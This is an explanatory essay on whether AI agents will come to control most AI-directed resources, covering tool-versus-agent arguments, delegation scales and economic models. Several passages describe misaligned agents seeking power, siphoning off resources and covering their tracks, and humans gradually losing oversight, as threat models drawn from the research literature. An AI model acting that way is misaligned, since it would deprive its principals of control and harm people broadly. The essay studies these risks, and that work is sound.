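# Whether AI agents would come to control most AI-directed resources, and when that control would serve bad ends

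## The claim and the terms it uses

AI agents are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking many actions without a person choosing each one. An agent can repair software, shop online or operate a computer much as an office worker would. Other AI systems only answer questions, make predictions or draw up plans, and leave any action to people. Both kinds increasingly direct money, machinery and decisions. Researchers who worry about catastrophic risk have asked which kind will come to control most of these resources, and what would happen then.

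One answer is that agents will come to control most of the resources that AI directs, and that in certain circumstances this control will serve bad ends, meaning outcomes gravely contrary to human interests. Neither claim implies the other. Agents could control nearly every AI-directed budget and serve people well, and one agent with a modest budget could do serious harm even if people controlled everything else.

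### Terms

"Agent" has no standard definition, even among the companies that sell agents. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares definitions from two of them. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", and Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own processes and use of software tools. OpenAI's definition emphasizes that the system works for someone, while Anthropic's emphasizes that the model chooses how to do the work.

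Many researchers treat agency as a matter of degree. *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an OpenAI white paper by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, grades a system's agency by how hard and varied its goals are, how complicated its surroundings are, how well it adapts to surprises and how little supervision it needs. In its example, a user asks an assistant for help baking a good chocolate cake tonight, and the assistant works out the ingredients, finds sellers and has everything delivered with a printed recipe. A *tool AI* given the same request would write a shopping list and leave the shopping to the user.

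Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, describe agency using overlapping characteristics: how far a system works out its own method, how directly it affects the world, how consistently it pursues an objective and how far ahead it plans. To produce a literature review with a search engine, a user has to type queries, read papers and compile notes, whereas a more agentic system needs only the topic. Chan and colleagues do not count every unattended machine as an agent. Many factory robots, for example, run for long periods without an operator but work only inside the factory and affect only the product.

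How "agent" is defined affects the forecast. A stock program that reorders printer ink whenever the shelf runs low acts without anyone's approval, but it doesn't plan. The ink budget counts towards the first half of the claim only if the definition is loose enough to include such programs. An economy makes many automated payments like this, so whether agents control "most" AI-directed resources could depend on the definition alone.

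*Resources* are anything that helps people get things done, such as money, computing power, energy, machines, access to data, staff time and legal authority. A resource is *AI-directed* when an AI system determines in practice how it is used, regardless of who owns it. Tool AI can direct resources in this sense. If a loan clerk always follows the software's credit score, the software determines who gets the money, even though the clerk signs the loan.

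*Effective control* is the power to settle how a resource gets used, as distinct from legal ownership or formal authority. Savers own the money in a pension fund, and the fund manager decides what to buy with it. (Whether the owners of agent-run assets could take back control when they wanted it is a dispute of its own.)

A *principal* is the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The term comes from principal-agent theory in economics, which studies delegation between parties with different incentives and information, such as a house seller and an estate agent. The cake assistant's obvious principal is the hungry user. But Shavit and colleagues point out that other parties also shape what an agent does: the developer that trained the underlying model, and the deployer that built a product on it and gave it the tools to act. An agent can have instructions from all of them,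 and those instructions may conflict.

An agent is *misaligned* when its goals differ from those its developers or principals meant it to have. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Carlsmith compares misaligned behaviour to that of an employee who steals from the company, who is competent but pursues the wrong goal, rather than one who gives a bad presentation. In practice, misalignment and incompetence can look alike. Shavit and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan when a user outside Japan asks for supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The purchase alone doesn't show whether the assistant misjudged how to get the supplies or was pursuing a different goal. Carlsmith concedes that he has no rigorous way to separate faulty objectives from other faults, and relies on the intuitive distinction.

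### Where the claim comes from

The two-part claim comes from a broader argument that advanced AI could take control of the future from humans. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this argument the Problem of Power-Seeking in *Artificial Intelligence*, a philosophical review, and treat it as one of two influential arguments for catastrophic risk. Grace and Young (2024) give a very short version in *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk*, which says that people will build agents, will fail to give them goals compatible with human welfare, and will build or select them to be highly competent, so AI systems will primarily control the future.

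Katja Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, had earlier written out a longer form in order to list the holes in it. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparably permanent loss), divides the case into three parts:

1. Any given superhuman AI system is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed work is worth money, training may produce goal-directed systems that nobody set out to make, and systems with some goal-directedness may become more consistent in it over time.
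2. The outcomes such systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe. Safe and useful goals are hard to find. Harmful goals that are useful for a while, such as maximising a company's revenue, are easy to find. And training may instil goals other than the intended ones.
3. If most of these systems have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because they will have the power to make it so. They might gain that power quickly, through overwhelming technology or strategy, or slowly, by accumulating power and resources that come more easily to them than to people.

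Grace's first part supports the forecast about agents, and the second supports the claim about bad ends. The third supports both, and its slow branch nearly restates the forecast. Grace concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how anyone could find it overwhelmingly likely.

Carlsmith argues from six premises and assigns each a probability, assuming the earlier ones are true. The argument concerns what he calls APS systems, short for "advanced", "planning" and "strategically aware". Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer real power today, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion. It makes and executes plans using a model of the world good enough to represent the effects of gaining power over people.

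| Carlsmith's premise, for the period to 2070 | Probability | Half of the claim it supplies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Building APS systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | First |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | First |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | Second |
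| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in such ways, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Second |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | Both |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | Second |

The six probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith raised the total to above 10% in May 2022, and reported that low and high inputs gave a range of roughly 1% to 40% around the original figure, so the numbers are more useful for locating doubts than for forecasting. The first two probabilities multiply to 52% and the last four to about 10%, so most of the doubt is about the last four premises. The estimate for the first premise, 65%, is the most out of date. Carlsmith thought that the systems of 2021 lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both, and 65% looks low now that companies sell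 agents.

Neither Grace nor Carlsmith quite claims that agents would control most AI-directed resources. Grace's first part, about "any given" system, would come close if systems controlled roughly equal resources. But AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents*, a 2024 rewording, makes the weaker claim that at least some superhuman systems are likely to be goal-directed. That may be enough for danger, but it doesn't establish a majority. Carlsmith expects APS systems to arrive among a wide variety of other AI systems, and allows that APS systems may not matter much.

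Carlsmith's terms also differ from those used here. He counts a system that can only answer questions as an agentic planner if it plans how to answer them. Premise 2 could therefore come true in an economy full of question-answering tools, even if agents in the sense used here controlled no resources. The forecast needs separate arguments for why buyers would prefer agents to advisers and why owners would hand over control.

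In Carlsmith's premises, misaligned systems seek power and humans lose it as a result. The two-part claim also covers cases where AI agents first gain control through ordinary delegation and trouble follows. Ajeya Cotra, another researcher on AI risk, described a world like this in a 2023 passage that AI Impacts quotes. AI advisers and employees would make a huge volume of business, government and military decisions, and people would do little more than rubber-stamp them. Cotra argued that if those systems had misaligned goals, it could be very easy for them to siphon off resources and cover their tracks.

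### How much "most" amounts to

A majority of AI-directed resources may be a large or a small share of all resources. Suppose the world has 100 units of resources, AI directs 60 of them, and agents direct 45 of those 60. Agents then direct 75% of AI-directed resources and 45% of all resources. If AI instead directs only 5 units and agents direct 4 of them, agents direct 80% of AI-directed resources but only 4% of all resources. The first half of the claim is true in both cases, but little is at stake in the second.

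In symbols, if *T* is the total, *A* the part that AI directs and *G* the part that agents direct, the first half says that *G*/*A* is more than one half. The stakes depend on *G*/*T*, which equals *G*/*A* multiplied by *A*/*T*. So the forecast can also fail while the stakes stay high:

| AI directs (of 100) | Agents direct | Agents' share of what AI directs | Agents' share of the whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
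| 60 | 45 | 75% | 45% |
| 5 | 4 | 80% | 4% |
| 90 | 40 | 44% | 40% |

In the last row, tool AI directs more resources than agents do, so the first half of the claim is false there, even though agents direct ten times as much as in the row above.

Grace argues similarly that AI systems probably can't take over the world if their combined thinking power is slightly more than that of John von Neumann, a legendary mathematician, but probably can if it equals that of a million human civilisations. Grace also asks how much of that thinking would go towards the systems' own goals rather than the tasks people set them. The same question applies to resources. If a tenth of the agents' 45 units served bad ends, that would be 4.5 units, more than agents hold for all purposes in the 5-unit world.

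The units are a simplification. Nobody has a common measure for a warehouse, a day of computing time and the legal authority to approve a loan, and a small holding of the right kind, such as the controls of a power grid, could matter more than a large sum of money. The 45 units also don't have to belong to one agent. Carlsmith stresses that humans could lose out to many competing systems, none of them dominant. But agents with conflicting goals might get in one another's way, and thousands of them holding 45 units between them do not form a single bloc.

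### A scale of delegation

The amount of control a principal gives up also varies. *Delegation* means giving an agent authority to use resources within stated limits. Engineers have graded such arrangements for decades, a practice that *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for operating undersea machines by remote control. For AI agents, it adopts the five levels from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer.

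Their scale measures how involved the user is in a task. The claim about resources needs a slightly different scale, one that measures who can decide how a budget or a machine is used. The two scales mostly match. The examples below imagine an agent that buys advertising for a small firm.

| What the agent does | In the small firm | Nearest user role in Feng and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommends | Suggests which advertisements to buy | Operator |
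| Acts after approval | Places the order once the manager says yes | Operator, if the user approves each action; collaborator or consultant, if the user approves a plan |
| Acts within limits | Spends up to £500 a week and asks about anything larger | Approver |
| Sets its own budgets, with review afterwards | Decides the quarter's spending; the manager reads the report | Observer |
| Holds resources people cannot readily take back | Runs the accounts and contracts that the firm now needs in order to trade | None |

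The published scale doesn't go as far as the last row. Even at the observer level, where the user can watch the activity logs but can't change the agent's course, Feng and colleagues leave the user an emergency off-switch. Using it stops the agent but doesn't return money already spent, and the firm still needs someone or something to run its accounts the next morning.

Limits, the middle row, can take several forms. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) describes delegation that may cover only some of the principal's powers, apply only under set conditions (within the European Union, for instance), expire, require several principals to authorise it together, or be passed on to other agents only a set number of times. It also observes that restricting which resources an agent can reach is easier than restricting everything it might do. This makes access to resources one of the more practical places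 to set a limit.

Feng and colleagues argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very able agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a simple agent that runs calculations unattended has high autonomy. On this view, resources don't move down the table just because models improve. People also have to give agents more autonomy, whether they decide to or drift into it. The rows can also differ less in practice than their definitions suggest. Feng and colleagues judge that an agent that can earn revenue once a user grants a simple approval poses similar risks to one that needs no approval.

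### Three routes to bad ends

Agents' control of resources could go badly because of the agents' own goals, their principals' aims, or competition that nobody directs.

Grace and Carlsmith have in mind the route through agents' own goals. A misaligned agent might engage in *power-seeking*, acquiring or keeping more resources and influence than its principals intended, because money and power help with many different goals (*instrumental convergence*). Carlsmith concentrates on power-seeking because the harm from systems that don't seek power is "more easily limited by the power they already have". That limit weakens as delegation grows, since an agent that already directs a large budget has less need to seek another before it can do damage. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) judges that most present systems arguably have no hidden agenda, though their alignment can still fail in other ways.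 It expects the situation to change in economies where agents act for many people, organisations and other agents whose objectives are unknown.

An agent can also serve a bad end by doing exactly what its principal wants. The principal may be a would-be dictator or, less obviously, a decent person with too much power. AI Impacts gives the example of a utilitarian, a deep ecologist and a Christian who might agree on policy today. With arbitrary power, the utilitarian might fill the world with efficient pleasure-producing machines, the ecologist might return it to nature, and the Christian might build magnificent churches. Each could regard the others' futures as a radical loss. Carlsmith's 5% estimate excludes cases in which AI empowers the wrong people, so it doesn't cover the whole danger.

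Competition can lead to bad ends even without a misaligned agent or a bad principal. AI Impacts' *List of arguments that AI poses an existential risk* describes this as a selection process in which behaviour that survives well spreads, even if every party dislikes the result, and says AI may make the competition more intense. A firm that keeps people in charge of its spending may lose to one that doesn't.

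The best-known version is *gradual disempowerment*, a slow loss of human influence with no sudden takeover, which Kulveit and colleagues introduced in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, describes three strands, in which AI replaces people's work and economic decisions, floods culture with AI-made content, and runs a state that is effective but no longer democratic. *Gradual Disempowerment* also includes a milder economic variant, in which people might stay rich through owning capital or through government payments while AI systems commanded a growing share of resources and made more of the decisions. Output would rise and the economy would look healthy. Eventually, almost all activity might go into things like vast computing infrastructure to pursue goals that mean nothing to people, even though no agent had disobeyed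 its principal.

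## Why agents would be preferred to AI that only advises

If AI that only advises worked as well as agents, people could have most of AI's benefits without giving agents control of any money or machines. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in May 2012 that it might. His argument was part of a critique of the Singularity Institute, a group that hoped to build safe superhuman AI, and a reader reposted that part as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*.

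Karnofsky's main example of a tool was Google Maps. The program considers several routes, scores them on things like distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. In Karnofsky's terms, a tool calculates which action would score highest on some measure, given a fixed set of data, and then summarises the result for a person. An agent makes the same calculation and then carries out the action. Programmers can usually keep the calculation and leave out the execution. For example, IBM's Watson, which competed on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, could have displayed its candidate answers with a score next to each.

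Karnofsky thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can do, should by default be pictured as a tool, because all the software he knew of could easily run as one. He also thought a tool would be far safer, since it would have no goal that deceiving the user could serve. He was "not highly confident" that intelligence always divides into calculating and executing. If it does, agents are easy to build too, because anyone with a good tool can replace the instruction to display the best action with an instruction to carry it out. A world of tools therefore depends on people continuing to prefer AI that only advises.

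Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute answered in *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (2012) that most software doesn't advise anyone. A computer reallocates its memory without user approval, a car adjusts its own fuel mix, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. People mostly notice the small part of software that interacts with them. For the rest, Yudkowsky argued, getting advice from a human takes too much time or money, or adds too little. Few of these programs are agents in the sense used here, since most, like the fuel controller, don't plan. The examples show that people readily let software act, but not that they would choose a planning agent over an adviser.

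### The cost of waiting for a person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern, makes a fuller case for agents. It argues that agents are better at acting and that learning to act makes them better at thinking.

The first part starts from what people want. A traveller wants to be at the destination without driving, and good directions are a substitute for that. Advice also has to wait for someone to read it and act on it. Gwern applies Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much a process speeds up when only part of it gets faster:

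speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the original time that human review takes, and *s* is how many times faster the rest becomes. If a ten-hour job includes one hour of review, *f* is 0.1. If AI does the other nine hours 100 times faster, they take 5.4 minutes, but the review still takes an hour. The whole job then takes about 65 minutes, so it is roughly 9 times faster than before. In Gwern's example, a human overseer accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, so a faster algorithm can at most double the system's speed.

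| Share of time taken by review | Rest runs 10 times faster | Rest runs 100 times faster | Rest runs 1,000 times faster |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 9.9 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 91 times |
| None | 10 times | 100 times | 1,000 times |

The pressure to replace human reviewers grows as AI improves, as the second row shows. If review originally took a tenth of the total time, making the AI 1,000 times faster instead of 100 times raises the overall speed-up only from 9.2 to 9.9, whereas with no review the speed-up rises tenfold. Gwern expects that firms may eventually replace the reviewer with an AI, even one that is worse in many other respects.

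Human reviewers can also make the result worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a computer play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players let the computer do most of the playing and picked among its suggestions. From around 2007, by Gwern's account, teams increasingly won because the opposing human made a mistake, sometimes just a wrong click. But chess is unusually favourable to the machine, because the rules are fixed and both sides agree on what counts as winning. A person reviewing a company's budget may know things about the company's aims that nobody has written down.

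The reviewer could also spend less than the hour assumed in the arithmetic, by checking a sample of the work, approving a plan once at the start, or using other software to help. And human review is often not the slowest step. Suppose a drug project spends 80% of its time on a clinical trial, 5% on review and 15% on planning and analysis. If AI made the planning and analysis instant, the project would run 1.18 times faster with review and 1.25 times faster without it. Few companies would drop the review for that gain. Amdahl's law is a strong argument for agents in trading or advertising, where decisions are quick and numerous, but a weak one for work that has to wait on slow outside processes such as clinical trials.

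Review is also less useful if the reviewer can't judge the advice. Yudkowsky points out that someone who asks Deep Blue, the chess computer, why a pawn has to move will get a search tree of billions of possible move sequences. Someone whose AI proposes a DNA sequence for a cancer-curing protein may be unable to check that the protein will even fold as predicted. A reviewer who accepts such answers without being able to check them adds delay and little judgement. A firm might respond by dropping the reviewer or by refusing to use the system where mistakes would be serious.

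### Whether acting improves thinking

Gwern's second reply is that a system learns faster if it can choose what to look at. This is the more surprising reply, because Karnofsky had assumed that removing the ability to act would leave the intelligence intact. Suppose a laboratory wants to find the temperature at which a glue fails, to within a thousandth of the possible range. It would need around 1,000 tests at random temperatures, but only ten if each test splits the remaining range in half. In some theoretical results that Gwern cites, a passive learner needs a number of examples proportional to 1/ε to reach an error rate of ε, while a learner that picks its own examples needs a number proportional to log(1/ε).

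One of the essay's examples is the Go program AlphaGo, which first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games. This made it about as good as a professional, and it then became superhuman by playing against itself. Go programs that learn only from human games can also respond badly to moves so poor that no human in the data played them. Another example is YouTube, whose developers replaced a system that predicted the next video a user would watch with one trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and learns from the rewards that follow. The new system took account of the later effects of its recommendations, and its lead developer reported the site's largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

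However, many of the "actions" in this argument happen during training or inside a computation. Gwern counts a neural network's choice of which part of an image to examine, or how long to keep calculating, as a form of agency. A system can make these choices and still only answer questions. Once trained, AlphaGo could show the best move to a human player, who would then place the stone. So the argument is a good reason to expect that the best advisers will be trained much as agents are, but a weaker reason to put a trained adviser in charge of a budget.

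The difference between agents and AI that only advises narrows when a system can learn only from real consequences. A robot arm that never tries to grip anything will rarely find the long sequence of movements that works, and an advertising system that never places an advertisement has to rely on other people's records. Karnofsky answered that a tool could recommend which data to collect, and that people could gradually stop reviewing steps that had proved reliable. That would work, but once people have stopped reviewing enough steps, the tool has become an agent.

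Gwern also offers what the essay calls a trivial proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can always choose only to advise, so its options include everything a tool can do, and adding options never makes the best one worse. Gwern says this holds only if the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help and looks far enough ahead to benefit from its early experiments.

The proof also assumes that the agent and the buyer agree on what is best. Suppose that advising is worth 10 to both of them and an ordinary action is worth 12 to both. A third action is worth 15 by the agent's measure but −50 to the buyer. The agent takes the third action, and the buyer would have been better off with a tool. The proof leaves out the costs of building and supervising an agent, too. Even if all the conditions hold, it shows only that the agent is at least as good as the tool, so the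 two could be tied. In practice, the alternative to an agent is a person using a tool, and that person may be able to do things the agent can't, such as take legal responsibility for a contract. Neither set of options then contains the other, so the proof doesn't show which is better.

### A model of two economies

*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, estimates what an economy would lose by using AI only as a tool. It compares two imaginary economies from 2025 to 2045. In "Tool World", AI helps people but never works by itself. In "Agent World", agents can do any job at least as well as an average person, and firms can create more of them by buying more computing hardware.

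Output in both worlds depends on physical capital, technology and labour. Labour in Tool World is the number of human workers, *L*, which grows by 0.7% a year at first and 0.5% by the end. In Agent World it is *L* + *ωN*, where *N* is the number of agents and *ω* is the number of workers each agent can replace, between 1 and 10. Technology improves as researchers find new ideas, which get harder to find over time. Tools make each human researcher 10% to 90% more productive, while agents add to the number of researchers. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges.

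Agent World grew by an average of 5.8% a year and Tool World by 2.0%. The gap averaged 3.8 percentage points, with a median of 2.6. By 2045, Agent World's economy was about 3.6 times larger on average. Extreme runs raised that average a lot, and in some of them the agent economy ended up several orders of magnitude larger. Compounded over twenty years, the median gap produces an economy only about 1.7 times larger. Tool World grew faster in roughly 2% of runs, by about 0.1 points a year, when agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

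Sytsma acknowledges that much of the gap comes from how the two worlds are defined. By definition, human population growth limits Tool World but not Agent World. The tools are also fairly weak. They speed up research but don't directly help an accountant or a builder, so Tool World grows only 0.2 percentage points a year faster than an economy with no AI. By contrast, Sytsma assumes that agents are safe and do what people want, that the transition is smooth, and that agents and human workers are perfect substitutes. Sytsma notes that research on existing AI has tended to find that people and AI complement each other, in which case agents would add less. The input that mattered most was how many agents a given amount of computing power can run, and its range spans a factor of a thousand.

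Sytsma describes the result as an upper bound on the economic gains, and it is best read that way. It shows that large gains are possible if agents can replace people almost everywhere, but it can't show that they will be able to, or how a firm should choose between an agent and a tool much better than those in the model.

Two other results complicate the case for agents. Economies in which agents made up less than a quarter of the research workforce grew only slightly faster than Tool World. The large gains, of more than 15 percentage points a year by 2045, came where agents made up over 90%. Sytsma also calculated that Tool World's unmodelled benefits, such as safety, would need to be worth 1.2 to 2.8 times the annual output of 2025, depending on attitudes to risk, to make up for its slower growth through 2045. Sytsma calls this relatively modest, given that the benefits might include avoiding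 a catastrophe. But the calculation is for a whole society, and a single firm would keep much of the profit from its own agents while bearing only a small part of any catastrophe.

### Weaker agents and better-equipped people

Grace questions how goal-directed an agent needs to be to be worth buying. A perfect maximiser would take every opportunity to advance its goal. If it were a thermostat, it might upgrade the house, buy research and eventually build a mining empire to keep one room at 68 degrees Fahrenheit. Grace suggests that buyers could be content with *weak pseudo-agents*, which make an outcome much more likely without searching for new ways to bring it about. For example, a household robot that worked from a huge number of fixed responses to particular situations would tidy the house reliably, with no tendency to seek more power or make itself more consistent.

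If agents that pursue goals relentlessly tend to cause damage, their buyers will suffer some of it, which gives them some reason to choose weak pseudo-agents instead. Grace observes that employers often prefer staff who predictably follow rules to staff who advance the company's success in unforeseen ways. But Grace concedes that weak pseudo-agents would do the work less well than maximisers, and that the market would probably supply more agency than is good for society, because some of the damage falls on other people. A robot with fixed responses would also struggle in a house unlike any its designers had planned for. The more varied the work, the more a buyer would pay for an agent that can find new methods.

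Weak pseudo-agents still count as agents here, so the forecast would be true if they controlled most AI-directed resources. But the argument that such control leads to bad ends would be weaker.

Grace's next objection bears on the forecast itself. The fair comparison for an agent, Grace argues, is a person with the best available tools. An agent that makes art would be much faster than a human artist of 2015, but perhaps hardly faster than one in late 2022 with an image generator. Grace lists three advantages that agents might keep:

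- An equivalent tool might not exist, for example if training a system that capable always produces an agent.
- An agent knows the final goal at every step, while a tool that handles one part of the job does not.
- Using an ability of one's own is smoother than using a tool. Someone who can multiply quickly in their head will do it more often than someone who has to get out a calculator.

The third advantage matters most for small, quick tasks. When someone is making a large financial decision, the time it takes to fetch a calculator hardly matters. Grace therefore imagines a world in which agents handle rapid exchanges and people with tools do most advanced science. But large tasks usually consist of small ones. If a scientist's project involves 500 minor queries and each requires half a minute of switching between the work and the tool, the switching takes more than four hours. An agent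 that handles the whole sequence saves most of that time, even if the scientist makes every important decision. Many resources also move through small, routine purchases and payments, where this advantage is greatest.

Distrust is a reason not to use agents. Grace calls AI systems intrinsically untrustworthy as employees, because people don't understand them well enough to know what they value or how they will behave. Even a perfectly aligned agent costs more to use if its owner can't verify the alignment. Suppose an agent saves a firm £50 per order compared with a clerk using a tool, but one order in a thousand goes badly wrong. If each such mistake costs £20,000, the expected loss is £20 per order and the agent is still worth using, but at £100,000 per mistake the expected loss is £100 and the clerk is cheaper. On this reasoning, agents would first take over decisions where mistakes cost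 little and can be reversed, and how many other decisions they took over would depend on how reliable they became.

### AI services and Scientist AI

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) doubts that anyone needs a general-purpose agent. He argues that people want services, such as translation, driving or spacecraft design, and that a collection of different systems could provide them, each with a bounded task. Some of these systems would develop new services, so the collection could eventually do anything an AGI agent could. Drexler calls this *comprehensive AI services*. In his view, agents that modify themselves and pursue open-ended goals offer "no compelling value" beyond it, and they lack the advantages of separate services, which let people test each component and have independent systems check one another's work.

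This depends on how easily people can produce a new service. In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that the tasks in a modern economy are too varied for special-purpose software to cover, and that some would change before anyone finished writing software for them. Drexler answers that AI would automate the software development too. Companies have since moved partly away from his picture by building many products on one general-purpose model. They can still give such a model a narrow task and narrow permissions, which keeps some of the safety advantages, but the systems are less separate than Drexler had in mind.

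Drexler's services model also includes stable agents with focused tasks, though he objects to open-ended ones. He expects AI to take direct control of fast "tactical" decisions, such as guiding missiles or trading shares, because people are too slow. People can still make the strategic decisions, because a system that can make excellent decisions can also suggest excellent options for them to choose from. They can keep control of strategy even when responses must be fast. US nuclear strategy, for example, provides for swift retaliation, and officials have revised it over decades. Drexler therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority.

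All of this could be true while agents control most AI-directed resources. A company's board might approve a plan once a year and have agents place every order under it. The board would still set the strategy, but the agents would decide from day to day how to spend nearly all the company's money. Who has effective control depends on how much the plan leaves open. Drexler grants that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents, and thinks people will probably build AGI agents unless someone actively prevents it, because so many want to.

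More recently, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" intended to have no agency at all. One of its two components would generate theories to explain data, and the other would answer questions by estimating how probable an answer is given those theories. Training would reward good explanations, regardless of how the system's answers affected the world. Predictions can still influence events, as when an election forecast changes how people vote, so users could ask what would happen in an imagined world where the system doesn't exist. Bengio and colleagues expect a Scientist AI to become safer and more accurate with more computing power, because it would get closer to the single best solution to its training objective.

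They also dispute the need for agents in research. The system's probability estimates could be used to design good experiments, which people would then carry out. This partly answers Gwern's second argument, since an adviser that chooses experiments well gets some of the benefit of active learning. It doesn't answer the first, because people still have to run the experiments.

As of that February 2025 paper, Scientist AI was a research plan that nobody had yet built, so Bengio and colleagues could only argue that it would be safe and perform well. They foresee it helping human scientists, helping researchers build smarter AI more safely, and acting as a guardrail on agents. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action causes harm and block the action if the risk were too high. This automatic check could be much faster than a human one, so it might remove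 most of the delay caused by human supervision. It would also make agents easier to trust, and so more attractive to buyers. A successful Scientist AI could therefore increase the share of resources that agents control while making that control less dangerous.

### The hard case of navigation apps

Karnofsky uses navigation apps as his model of a tool, and Gwern uses the same apps to argue that the distinction between tools and agents breaks down. An app only displays a route, but drivers are meant to follow it, and Gwern says, without giving figures, that many do so blindly. When they do, their fuel and time are AI-directed resources. If every driver takes the route that looks fastest for them, everyone's journey can get slower, and people in Los Angeles and elsewhere have blamed the apps for making traffic worse.

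Gwern goes further and calls Google Maps a possible "secret agent". Google presumably runs constant experiments on what the app displays, keeps whatever increases usage or advertising revenue, and learns from how drivers move in response. The service as a whole then pursues a goal over many steps by acting on the world through drivers. This is an inference about how Google works, and it leaves out the engineers who choose the goal and can reverse a change. Karnofsky's description still holds for any single journey, because the driver can refuse the route, while a passenger in a self-driving car might not be able to.

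A navigation app is thus a tool or an agent depending on whether one looks at a single journey or the whole service. This choice can change the answer to the forecast, even if the services themselves operate exactly as before. In the earlier example, AI directs 90 units of resources, of which agents direct 40 and tools direct 50, so tools have the majority. If 10 of the tools' units pass through services like this one, and those services count as agents, then agents direct 50 of the 90 units, or 56%.

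## Why people would hand agents control of money, machines and decisions

A buyer who prefers an agent to an adviser can still keep control of the money. For example, a wholesaler's AI agent could compare suppliers, negotiate prices and fill in every order form, but leave a manager to approve each payment. Agents would control most AI-directed resources only if principals also let them spend without that approval.

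### Four incentives

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit and colleagues describe four market incentives that could drive a move to an economy dominated by AI.

*Competitive pressure* most directly affects how much authority people give agents. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems to eventually make better and faster decisions about investments, supply chains and resource allocation. A company that insists on strict human oversight could then fall behind one that lets its systems decide, perhaps far enough to go out of business. For example, a wholesaler whose agent needs a manager's approval to pay may miss a ten-minute discount that a competitor's agent can accept immediately.

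AI is also easier to scale than human labour. A human expert takes years to train and can't be copied, but a company with one good AI purchasing agent can run a thousand copies of it, day and night and in any country, for the price of the computing power. Kulveit and colleagues expect investors to favour businesses that can grow this way.

The third incentive comes from *governance gaps*. Employers have to deal with minimum wages, safety standards, social security contributions and income tax, whereas AI systems, according to Kulveit and colleagues, operate in a regulatory vacuum with few equivalent costs. "Vacuum" is too strong for some industries, since a bank has to answer for its lending whether a clerk or a program approved the loan. But a payroll tax makes only the clerk more expensive, which gives the bank a reason to choose the program even when the two work equally well.

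Finally, companies and workers may stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over, which Kulveit and colleagues call *anticipatory disinvestment*. A firm that expects agents to do its accounts in five years has little reason to train junior accountants now. Five years later it has few experienced accountants, so it needs the agents even if they are worse than it had hoped.

The last three incentives mostly explain why people would give agents tasks. A payroll tax, for example, makes a clerk more expensive to employ whether or not the agent replacing the clerk can sign cheques. These incentives give agents authority only indirectly, because a firm with a thousand cheap agents and few experienced staff will struggle to check what the agents do. Kulveit and colleagues argue for the direction of these pressures but don't estimate their strength, so the list doesn't show how fast authority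 would move to agents or where it would stop.

### The cost of checking

Kulveit and colleagues doubt that close oversight would preserve human influence, because AI labour would be too fast, large and complex for people to follow. Suppose a company runs 200 agents that each make 50 decisions an hour, and a person needs 30 seconds to review a decision. Reviewing an hour's decisions takes about 83 hours, so the company needs 84 reviewers to keep up. If the agents may settle 99% of decisions themselves and refer only the largest 1%, one reviewer is enough. The company saves 83 salaries by granting authority, even if it thinks the reviewers have better judgement than the agents. (This is a separate cost from the delay that Amdahl's law describes, and it remains when nobody is in a hurry.)

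The company could have a few reviewers work faster, but Shavit and colleagues warn that people who must approve many decisions quickly are less able to consider each one. At two seconds per decision, the reviewers would lose most of their effective control, even though they kept their formal authority. Shavit and colleagues also suggest giving users a ledger of the agent's actions to read afterwards, which slows the agent much less than waiting for approval. A ledger works best for actions that people can reverse.

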